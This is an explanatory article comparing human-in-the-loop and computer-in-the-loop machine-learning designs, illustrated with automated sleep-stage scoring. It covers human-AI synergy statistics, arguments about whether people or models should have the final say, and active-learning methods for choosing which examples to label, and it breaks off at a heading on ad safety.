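# Human-in-the-loop and computer-in-the-loop designs for machine learning

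## What human-in-the-loop and computer-in-the-loop mean

Human-in-the-loop and computer-in-the-loop designs divide a task differently between people and a machine-learning model. In a human-in-the-loop design, the model does the task, and people label examples for it, correct its output or supervise it. In a computer-in-the-loop design, sometimes called AI-in-the-loop or algorithm-in-the-loop, a person does the task and makes the decisions, while the model supplies analysis, predictions and estimates of their uncertainty. The same software can be used in either design with the same data, but the choice of design changes who is responsible, who typically makes the errors and who has the chance to learn.

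### Labels, training, predictions and confidence

Sleep medicine offers an example. A patient spends the night wearing sensors that record brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone and breathing. A sleep technologist then assigns a stage to each 30-second piece of the recording, called an epoch: wake, REM sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). The technologist also marks events such as pauses in breathing. This work, called scoring, takes up to two hours for an eight-hour night, according to *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025). A doctor then uses the result for diagnosis.

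A label is the answer a person attaches to an example, here "N2" for one epoch. Labels are judgements, and people can disagree about them. According to figures that Holm and colleagues collected, technologists disagree on as many as 14% of sleep stages and about a third of breathing events. Bechny, Monachino and van der Meer conclude that this disagreement limits scoring programs to about 80% accuracy.

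Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Those numbers then usually stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

A prediction is the model's output for a new example, and it can be about the present as well as the future. A typical scoring program calculates a probability for each of the five stages and reports the most probable one.

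Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Human scorers have no equivalent on the form: as Anderer, Ross and colleagues, in *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep*, point out, the rules force them to choose one stage even when the signals are ambiguous. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, condensed the five probabilities into a single measure of doubt, the Shannon entropy:

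$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An epoch with 95% probability on N2 and 5% on N3 has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If two stages are equally likely and the other three have zero probability, the entropy is exactly 1 bit, which Kang and colleagues used as their threshold for calling an epoch uncertain.

### One sleep laboratory, two designs

In the human-in-the-loop version, the software scores the whole night and flags the epochs it scored with low confidence. A technologist reviews the flagged epochs and changes any scores that look wrong, leaving the rest as they are.

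Kang and colleagues built such a system and tested it on 20 recordings, with a clinician as the reviewer. The software flagged between 18% and 81% of a night's epochs as uncertain, generally more for patients with severe sleep apnoea. The clinician saw the software's stages for the certain epochs and a blank for the uncertain ones. Kang and colleagues measured agreement with a reference scoring by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They report an average gain of 0.28 and a 60% saving in scoring time, but the gain in kappa is an upper limit because it comes from replacing every flagged epoch with the reference answer. When the clinician actually reviewed the flagged epochs, average kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.54, and agreement worsened on seven of the 20 recordings. Many of the flagged epochs lay on boundaries, such as wake against N1, where experts also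 disagree. Counting only the clinically important corrections brought the average to 0.64.

In the computer-in-the-loop version, a clinician chooses every sleep stage in the night's recording, with the software's suggestions and their probabilities shown beside the signals, and then makes the diagnosis. Holm and colleagues tested the scoring part of this design with 16 technologists, who scored the same hour of sleep with and without suggestions. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. Half the suggestions were labeled "AI", which made no significant difference. All of them actually came from a human scorer, so the experiment tested how people respond to advice, not how good a real program's advice would be.

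| | Technologist corrects the software | Clinician scores with the software's help |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the stage of an epoch | The software, unless the technologist changes it | The clinician, every time |
| Who diagnoses | A doctor, from the corrected scoring | The clinician |
| What the software passes to the person | Stages, with flags on doubtful epochs | Suggested stages, with probabilities |
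| What the person passes to the software | Corrections | Nothing, unless the clinic saves the final scores for training |
| Who can learn from the exchange | The software, if somebody retrains it on the corrections | The clinician, if the right answer ever comes back |

Real products don't always fit neatly into one category. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* describes a scoring program that marks its confidence in traffic-light colours so that reviewers know where to look. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* (Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar arrangement "human-in-the-loop". In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) also had technicians review a model's stages, but they called the result decision support and described full expert review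 as mandatory. If a technician must approve every epoch, the software only produces a draft, and the design is closer to computer-in-the-loop, whatever it is called.

The quality of the software also doesn't determine which column a clinic is in. *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* (Penzel and Salanitro, 2025) reports that certified programs now match technologists at sleep staging. But it also discusses a sleep centre where two experienced scorers agreed well with each other and unexpectedly poorly with the program, and it recommends automated scoring as a complement to expert judgement. At that time, certification covered only sleep stages. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine has since extended it to breathing events, arousals and limb movements through its *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program*.

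### Learning and transparency on each side

The last row of the table covers two different kinds of learning. A model learns when training changes its internal numbers, and this is tested by measuring its accuracy on recordings that were not used in training. A person has learned when she can do something she could not do before, which is tested by measuring her accuracy with the software switched off.

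Better results on a given night don't show that the software or the technologist has learned anything. A technologist may correct two hundred epochs this evening, but the software will make the same mistakes tomorrow unless someone retrains it. In the experiment by Holm and colleagues, technologists did better when the screen showed a correct suggestion, but the improvement may or may not last once the suggestions are gone.

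Both kinds of learning can happen around one system. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, use the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It trained on expert players' moves and later beat world-class professionals with moves they had not imagined. The professionals then changed how they played.

Transparency is how well the people concerned can tell what the system did, why, and how far to rely on it. It too differs between the designs, so there are four effects to distinguish. With people in the loop, the effects are whether their labels and corrections improve the model, and whether correcting it shows them what it has learned. With the computer in the loop, they are whether its help builds the person's skill or lets it fade, and whether its display lets her tell a good prediction from a bad one. Success on one is weak evidence of success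 on the others. For example, a technologist could correct thousands of sleep stages and greatly improve the next version of the software without finding out why it confuses wake with N1.

### Where the two names came from

The idea of the loop comes from control engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator could control the arms and sensors of a remote underwater vehicle with a computer's help. It emphasised supervisory control, in which the vehicle carries its own sensors, motors and computer and runs by itself for short stretches. A person monitors it from a distance, occasionally takes over, and reprograms it. Sensor readings go to the operator and instructions go back to the motors, forming a literal loop in which the next readings show what the instructions did.

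Interactive machine learning, which took shape in the early 2000s, brought people into a different loop, the one that trains the model. In conventional development, subject experts report problems to a machine-learning specialist, who adjusts the model and brings back a new version. Interactive systems let those experts label data and make corrections themselves, then see the changed model soon afterwards. Wiethof (2022) notes in *Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that the approach suits fields such as medicine, where data are scarce and expert knowledge can partly make up for the shortage.

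The reversed phrase, "computer in the loop", came later. In 2019, Dellermann and colleagues described AI "in the loop of human intelligence", where its predictions improve people's decisions, alongside the more familiar arrangement in which people train the model. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, developed the reversal into an approach to design. He argued that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control, and that designers should build powerful tools instead of imitating teammates. His essay *Human-Centered AI*, in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, used the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". He disliked the older phrase because it often implies that people who would prefer fully autonomous machines are grudgingly accepting human control. One of his examples of the alternative is a digital camera,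 which contains a great deal of AI but still lets the user take the picture she wants.

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) sharpen the distinction and argue that many systems are misnamed. They compare a video recommender with an assistant for physicians. A person may correct the recommender, but the recommender still picks the next video. When a physician prescribes steroids for a patient's painful knee, the assistant may warn her that the patient has diabetes. She can then change the prescription or decide that relieving the pain matters more. Her practice would exist without the assistant, which only makes it more efficient or effective. Natarajan and colleagues also describe how the two designs differ in control, sources of bias and evaluation, and suggest choosing between them largely by how well defined the task is.

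### How both sides can learn together

*Hybrid Intelligence* (Wiethof and Bittner, 2021), a literature review published between those two proposals, combined the designs instead of separating them. Wiethof and Bittner searched 2,098 publications for systems in which both the person and the model could learn, and kept 33. Wiethof reprints the review in full, with the count for each pattern.

Of the 33 publications, 25 cover decision support, which takes three forms. In assimilation (five publications), the person and the model adjust to each other in small steps. For example, Luong, Kumar and Lang asked people to judge loan applications, showed them the model's prediction and accuracy rate, then asked for a final decision. In exploitation (twelve), the person uses the model's analysis and in return validates or labels its output. The flagged sleep epochs would be an example if the corrections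 went back into training. In explanation (eight), the model displays its reasons, and the person can correct both the reasons and the answer. Kulesza and colleagues built a text classifier that works this way.

In exploration (four publications), the model shows the person some low-confidence results alongside high-confidence ones. The person may discover something unexpected, and the model learns from their clicks whether the low-confidence results were relevant. Integration (also four publications) treats the person and the model as one learning system. For example, a weighting rule may combine a person's forecast of a start-up's success with the model's.

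Wiethof and Bittner found that the person makes the final decision in most of these processes. Much of the literature on joint learning therefore describes a computer-in-the-loop design with an added training path. The evidence that the person learns is limited. One recurring measure counts how often people use the model's output or revise a decision after seeing it. This measures influence rather than learning, because it also counts people who abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one. Wiethof and Bittner found no established set of measures for either the person's or the model's learning.

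### The objection to the word "loop"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, a play on "greenwashing", that vendors and commentators mention a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without saying what the human does. They would drop the loop metaphor for nearly all deployed decision systems.

Wilson and colleagues base their argument on two meanings of "in the loop". A colleague who keeps someone in the loop about a project passes on information and normally expects no action. A control loop, like the one on the undersea vehicle, carries instructions back to the place the readings came from. Most decision systems have no such return path. They take in data from many sources and produce a decision that does not routinely go back to those sources. Wilson and colleagues accept the word "loop" for training, where people's feedback changes the model and the changed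 model draws new feedback. But nobody designed that loop as oversight, and the model in a deployed system has generally finished its training. They think "computer in the loop" is no better, because it still implies a circle and leaves unclear how the person and the machine work together, such as whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless somebody stops it, and whether its suggestion arrives before or after the person has formed a view.

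Vague wording can also have legal advantages. Some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so involving a person in name only can exempt a decision from them. Yet Wilson and colleagues stress that research gives little reason to assume that people oversee algorithms well.

Most of this holds for the sleep laboratory. The technologist's corrections go into the patient's file, and the software doesn't learn from them unless somebody retrains it. The claim that systems which learn from their users are nowhere near consequential use looks too strong. People already rate the answers of large language models with a thumbs up or down, as Natarajan and colleagues observe, and developers can train on those ratings.

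The practical answer is to state each time what is being decided, who or what decides it, and what feedback the decider gets. For the first version of the sleep system, the description might say that the software sets the stage of every epoch, a technologist may overrule it on the flagged ones, nobody retrains the software on her changes, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. This makes clear that the technologist is not a safeguard on the unflagged epochs. For the second version, it might say that the clinician sets every stage after seeing the software's suggestion, makes the diagnosis, and seldom finds out which stages she got wrong. The two names are harmless shorthand when accompanied by descriptions like these. However, the descriptions do not prove that the named decider has any effect. A clinician who accepts every suggestion does not change the scoring, and detecting this requires counting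 how often she overrules the software and checking whether the scoring is better when she does.

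## Deciding whether the person or the model has the final say

Checking whether it helps to let a person overrule the model requires measuring accuracy on the same cases in three ways: the person alone, the model alone, and the person after seeing the model's answer. Researchers call it augmentation when the person does better with the model than without it, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone. Most studies report only augmentation, which isn't enough to decide who should have the final say, because a person may improve a lot with the model's help and still do worse than the model alone.

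Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The person then sees the model's answers and makes the final decisions.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 790 | 790 |
| Only the model | 110 | 66 |
| Only the person | 60 | 36 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 892 |

Alone, the model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the person gets 850. They agree on 830 cases, where she has no reason to change her answer, and she has to choose between the two answers on the other 170. She adopts the model's answer in 60% of the 110 cases where it is right, which gains her 66 correct answers. She also adopts it in 40% of the 60 cases where it is wrong, which loses her 24. Her final score of 892 shows augmentation, because it is 42 higher than her score alone, but not synergy, because it is 8 lower than the model's.

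### What it takes to beat the better partner

Call the share of right advice she adopts *a* and the share of wrong advice she adopts *b*. Her final score is 790 + 110*a* + 60(1 − *b*), and it beats 900 only if

$$60(1-b) > 110(1-a)$$

The left side is the number of times she rightly overrules the model, here 36, and the right side is the number of times she wrongly overrules it, here 44. She therefore gets 8 fewer cases right than the model would alone. To get 901 right, she could accept the model's correct advice in 75 of the 110 cases instead of 66, or reject its wrong advice in 45 of the 60 instead of 36. If she settled every disagreement correctly, she would get 960 right.

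To beat the model, she has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If she accepts both at the same rate *a*, her score is 850 + 50*a*, which reaches the model's 900 only when she accepts every answer.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule. If the model is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, synergy occurs exactly when the person overrules the model rightly more often than wrongly. The researchers then counted overrules in seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a suggestion from a real or simulated AI system, and decided again.

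In the four studies that showed no synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians overruled it wrongly more often than rightly: 238 times to 202 for knee scans, 102 to 71 for heart traces, and 649 to 410 and 350 to 336 in two endoscopy studies. In the three studies that showed synergy, the clinicians overruled the AI rightly more often than wrongly, and they were more accurate than it was, though in one study by only a percentage point.

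Campagner and colleagues' own counts show that clinicians in these failures lost more by ignoring the AI than by deferring to it. The researchers instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. In the knee study, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it against right advice 238 times and switched to the right answer only 46 times. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice just 21 times. In the other three failures, clinicians also rejected right advice more often than they accepted it.

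A larger gain can still fall short of synergy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 736 dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model that cites medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but by the study's counts the model alone was right 87.5% of the time. When only the model was right, physicians adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When only the physician was right, they rejected the model's answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates are slightly better than those of the imaginary person above. But only the model was right in 171 cases, and only the physician in 48, so the physicians rejected right advice 61 times and wrong advice 31 times.

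### What two meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of the experiments measured the person, the model and the pair. Because one experiment may count correct diagnoses and another may grade essays, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

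$$g = J \times \frac{\text{mean with both} - \text{mean of baseline}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *J* is a correction factor for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and whichever of the person or the model did better alone for synergy.

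Average augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Synergy averaged −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so on average the pairs did worse than the better partner. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input, so the negative average is mostly evidence about computer-in-the-loop designs.

Two features of the experiments made a clear difference to synergy, and one was whether the person or the model performed better alone. Average synergy was 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the model was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the model 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the model 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging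 when to trust the model.

People's reluctance to change their minds could produce the same pattern. Suppose the person in the 1,000 cases adopts only 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice. She scores 877, well below the model's 900. If the two were swapped, so that she alone was right in 110 cases and the model alone in 60, she would score 907 with the same habits, more than the 900 she would score without advice. Sticking to one's own answer is therefore a good default only for the stronger partner.

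The other moderator was the type of task. Synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose from fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 average comes from only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero, but the difference between the two averages was significant. Showing the model's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

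In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, with an average augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came with a measurement of the AI alone, and their average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Without that measurement, the other results, more than nine-tenths of the total, can't show whether the person should have the final say.

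Augmentation was larger when the AI alone performed better than the person alone. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation in this analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested many moderators without correcting for multiple tests, and because features such as the task and the kind of participant overlap across studies.

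Results varied widely in both analyses, so a clinic can't predict its own result from an average *g*. *I*², the share of variation between results that chance in sampling does not explain, was above 92% for all four averages. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists' accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90% (the trial's text and summary differ), which was not significantly better than either AI-assisted group.

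The update also depends on automated work. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, from another company's model family, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with errors in up to about one paper in ten. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because both may misread an experiment in the same way. In addition, any paper the first agent wrongly discards never reaches the later stages. The negative sign for synergy looks more reliable than its exact size, because the earlier analysis, done by hand, also found it, and removing outlying experiments from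 the update shrank the figure to −0.20 but kept it negative.

Back-and-forth conversation with a model may help people more than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. People scored 55.5% alone. GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and people working with it scored higher still. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and people improved on questions the models could not solve alone. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment with one-way advice, they found that people who received advice did worse than those who didn't on every question the AI got wrong. Both language models date from 2024, and a stronger model would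 leave people fewer errors to catch. The result still suggests that some of the losses come from the form of the exchange. The chance to learn may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative signs of higher synergy where experimenters told people the correct answers afterwards.

### What else depends on the choice

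Accuracy is one consideration among several. The designs also differ in control, speed, labour cost, sources of bias, methods of evaluation and responsibility.

A person who supervises a model controls only the cases that reach her. Deciding every case would give her more control, but the model could still influence her decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, because whoever selects the evidence and the options can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. For example, a physician who chooses among three treatments on a screen has the final say over those three, but perhaps little say over a fourth that the model left out.

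The human-in-the-loop design is faster when people review only some of the cases, such as the flagged sleep epochs. Advising a person who decides every case saves less time, and sometimes none. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that was not significant. The two groups scored 76% and 74% respectively, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. In a later trial on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

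The hours of labour follow a similar pattern. At five minutes a case, a person who decides all 1,000 cases works for 83 hours, and one who reviews 100 of them works for a little over 8. But nobody knows which 170 cases the person and the model disagree on until the person has answered all 1,000 herself. A shorter review therefore needs a rule for choosing cases, and the reviewer can correct errors only in the cases it selects. The human-in-the-loop design also requires labelling work before it starts.

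Bias enters human-in-the-loop and computer-in-the-loop systems at different points. In human-in-the-loop systems, Natarajan and colleagues trace it to historical data and to the people who teach the model, who may be prejudiced or even malicious. Developers therefore have to judge how credible the teachers are. Computer-in-the-loop systems inherit the model's bias, and users may add their own by accepting only advice that confirms what they already think. The two biases can also reinforce each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number.

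Developers can evaluate a human-in-the-loop model largely by its accuracy on test data, but to evaluate a computer-in-the-loop system they have to study people using it. Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should judge such a system by its effect on the final goal, such as patients' health. These studies are slower and harder to repeat because, as Holzinger notes in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016), researchers can copy data and algorithms but not people.

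Sometimes the right answers are missing as well. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or requires cash bail. If the judge requires cash, nobody sees what the person would have done if released without it, which is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for testing a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

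Ben-Michael and colleagues solved part of the problem by showing the judge an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of hearings. The share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released is unknown, but on average it is the same with and without the recommendation, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The recommendation made the judge agree with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often and left the error rate unchanged. The researchers could calculate only a range for the algorithm acting alone, but this was enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to require cash bail from too many people who would have committed no crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the wider evidence on courts, finds that such tools have so far had at most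 modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a person's approval can become a formality, even though responsibility looks simpler when there is somebody to ask for reasons. A person who can't inspect the evidence, ask for further checks or refuse may still be blamed for an outcome she could not control. In a human-in-the-loop design, someone who reviews only the flagged cases faces the same risk if others assume that she checked the rest.

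### Well-defined tasks inside open-ended ones

Natarajan and colleagues would base the choice mainly on how well defined the task is. They favour automation with human supervision when people can specify the task and its right answers in advance, and a person supported by the model when the goal depends on circumstances that nobody can list beforehand. They give two examples from each of six fields.

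| Field | Model decides, people supervise | Person decides, model supports |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Choosing a treatment plan |
| Driving | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs | Managing inventory |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known defects | Designing quality assurance |
| Finance | Flagging fraud | Advising on investments |
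| Education | Grading assignments | Updating a curriculum |

Well-defined tasks are often part of larger tasks that are not well defined. Checking whether two drugs interact is fairly well defined, so a model can do it under supervision. But the check is part of diagnosing and treating a patient, which is not well defined and stays with the physician. Narrow tasks within a field tend to suit human-in-the-loop designs, while broader ones tend to suit computer-in-the-loop designs. A hospital can use both, with a model checking for drug interactions and a physician deciding what to prescribe.

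Before choosing either design, Natarajan and colleagues ask whether the task needs AI at all, given that people already do it. If it does, they ask whether the aim is speed or better results, what the hazards are, and how to measure the improvement objectively.

Their criterion is a useful start, but it leaves out relative accuracy and the harm an error can do. The meta-analyses found that relative accuracy matters a great deal, and it changes as models improve. Driverless taxis already carry passengers through city traffic, so the second row of the table looks dated. Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease may be well defined, but a false diagnosis can upend a patient's life, and glancing at doubtful scans may not be enough supervision.

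### Human authority at the cost of accuracy

One reason to leave the final say with a person, even where the model is more accurate, is that a count of right answers gives all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 analysis that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. In the 1,000 cases, the person prevents 36 of the model's errors and introduces 44 of her own. If the errors she prevents are on average more than 1.22 times as harmful as those she introduces (44 divided by 36), her involvement reduces the total harm. A hospital or court can measure whether they are, and should do so before relying on this argument.

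Other reasons for giving a person the final say don't depend on the model's results. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that public power must be traceable to a human decision-maker, because authorisation is a relationship between people. On this view, some government decisions lose their legitimacy if officials delegate them to an algorithm, however good it is. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes grading authority by risk, with people making the final decision wherever life safety or social justice is at stake. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, makes the narrower demand that a patient or clinician always be able to have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it, regardless of how well the system performs.

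The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, notes that a charity handling its own cases falls under that provision only if it acts on behalf of a public authority. Under its developers' own rule, the system may queue cases for human review, but a human must make any decision to reject someone, which is the decision that does the most harm when it is wrong.

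The first argument against giving a person the final say is that other people bear the extra errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, letting the model's answers stand would have produced 36 more right answers out of 736. With real patients, human authority would have meant more wrong diagnoses. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* concedes that the strongest objection to its position is about accountability, because a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than the bureaucracy it replaces and easier to inspect and challenge. An official's private reasons may be less transparent than a published scoring rule. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that the debate about oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person whose loan, treatment or liberty is at stake. For example, a judge's power to overrule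 a risk score does little for a defendant who cannot contest it.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a middle position in which people accept the advice of a demonstrably reliable system by default, and a human arbiter steps in when there is evidence that the system is mistaken or working outside its field. This works well for tasks where later facts show who was right, such as reading a scan that a biopsy will check. In such tasks, anyone who wants a person to overrule a more accurate model should have to show that overruling it helps. The approach works less well when a decision also depends on what somebody wants or deserves, such as whether a patient should accept a risk of side effects in return for less pain, because no test set contains the right answer.

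When a person has the final say, the organisation has to ensure that she can use it in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the conditions. She must know that she may overrule the model, and doing so must not harm her career, for example by lowering her cases per hour. She needs to see the model's confidence, main reasons and limits when she decides. Somebody should review her agreements with the model as well as her disagreements. Her training should include cases in which the model is known to be wrong, which let the organisation measure directly how often she catches its mistakes.

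## Choosing which examples people should label

Before a model can take over a task, people have to label examples, and expert labelling is slow. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio takes nearly seven hours. Unlabelled recordings, images and documents are often plentiful. When people can label only some of them, the simplest approach is to label a random sample. Active learning is meant to improve on this by using the model, or a rule applied to it, to select the examples people label next.

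### The active learning cycle

In the most common version, the developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and works in rounds:

1. People label a small random sample from the pool.
2. The developer trains a model on all the labels collected so far.
3. The model makes a prediction for every remaining example, and a selection rule converts each prediction into a score for how useful a label would be.
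4. The software selects the examples with the best scores, one at a time or in batches.
5. People label the selected examples.
6. The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out or new labels stop improving the model.

Settles describes a classifier that had to tell baseball messages from hockey messages among 2,000 online posts. Its accuracy was 81% with 30 labels on the posts it was least certain about, compared with 73% with 30 labels on random posts. A difference at one point could be due to chance, so researchers plot accuracy against the number of labels as a learning curve. Settles counts a selection rule as better than random sampling if its curve is higher at most or all points, as it was here for the first 100 labels.

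### Why choosing can save labels

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples in order of concentration, and every sample above some unknown cut-off is positive. The cut-off could be in any of 1,001 places. Labelling the middle sample rules out about half of them, and labelling the middle sample of those still undecided rules out about half of the rest. Ten labels are enough to find the cut-off this way, because 2¹⁰ (1,024) is more than 1,001. If the cut-off is near the middle, labelling ten random samples instead would leave about 180 undecided on average.

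The advantage grows with the size of the problem. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta notes that this kind of search needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million. In general, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels for randomly sampled examples but only log(1/ε) for chosen ones.

Real labels are noisier. A single wrong label at the midpoint would send the search into the wrong half, and many tasks have no clean cut-off at all. Dasgupta gives formulas for this case. Let ν be the error rate of the best classifier the method could possibly find, and ε the additional error the developer will accept. When ε is small compared with ν, the number of labels needed grows roughly as

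$$\frac{\nu}{\epsilon^2} \text{ for random sampling}, \qquad \frac{\nu^2}{\epsilon^2} \text{ for active learning}$$

The second is ν times the first. If even the best classifier gets 10% of cases wrong, active learning needs about a tenth as many labels, ignoring constants. That is still a large reduction, but much smaller than the one from 1,000 to 10.

### Three measures of uncertainty

The simplest selection rules choose the examples with the least certain predictions, which researchers call uncertainty sampling. Three measures are common. Least confidence looks only at the most probable answer, margin looks at the gap between the top two, and entropy, the measure Kang and colleagues used for sleep epochs, takes in all the probabilities. Write *p*₁ for the highest probability and *p*₂ for the second highest, and take two examples that could each belong to one of three classes:

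| Rule | Selects the example with | A (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | Highest 1 − *p*₁ | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | Lowest *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | Highest −Σ *p* log₂ *p* | 1.07 bits | 1.57 bits | B |

In example A, the model gives the third class almost no probability but can't separate the other two. In example B, one class is slightly ahead, but any of the three could be right. Margin suits a developer who mainly wants fewer wrong answers, because it picks examples where a small change in the model would change the answer. Entropy makes more sense if people will use the full set of probabilities. With only two classes, the three rules always select the same example, the one with a probability closest to 50%. All three rules depend on the model's probabilities, so poor calibration can lead people to label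 the wrong examples.

A more basic problem is that the model may be uncertain either because it has seen too few similar examples or because the example is ambiguous, like the sleep epochs on the border between wake and N1. A label helps much less when the example is ambiguous.

### Disagreement and diversity

One way to separate the two causes, called query by committee, is to train several models on the same labels and select the examples on which they disagree. Suppose two sleep models both give 50% to wake and 50% to N1 for one epoch. For another epoch, one model gives 95% to wake and the other gives 95% to N1. The average prediction is 50–50 both times, so a rule based on the average would treat the epochs the same. But the models agree that the first epoch is ambiguous. Their disagreement on the second shows that the existing labels are compatible with two different ways of scoring,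 and a new label will be evidence against one of them. The main drawback is having to train more models, although committees of two or three often work well.

Choosing examples by uncertainty or disagreement can produce repetitive batches. The 100 most uncertain images may be nearly identical, and labelling all of them would teach the model little more than labelling one. Diversity sampling spreads the labels out. For example, the core-set method chooses images so that every image in the pool is similar to at least one labelled image. Dasgupta describes the ideal case, in which the data form five clean clusters and five labels are enough, but calls it hopelessly optimistic because clusters may be mixed or may not match the labels at all. Diversity sampling can work without the model's probabilities, so it is useful in early rounds, when those are poor. However, it also uses labels on easy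 examples, so many systems combine the approaches.

### Fewer expert labels for ad safety

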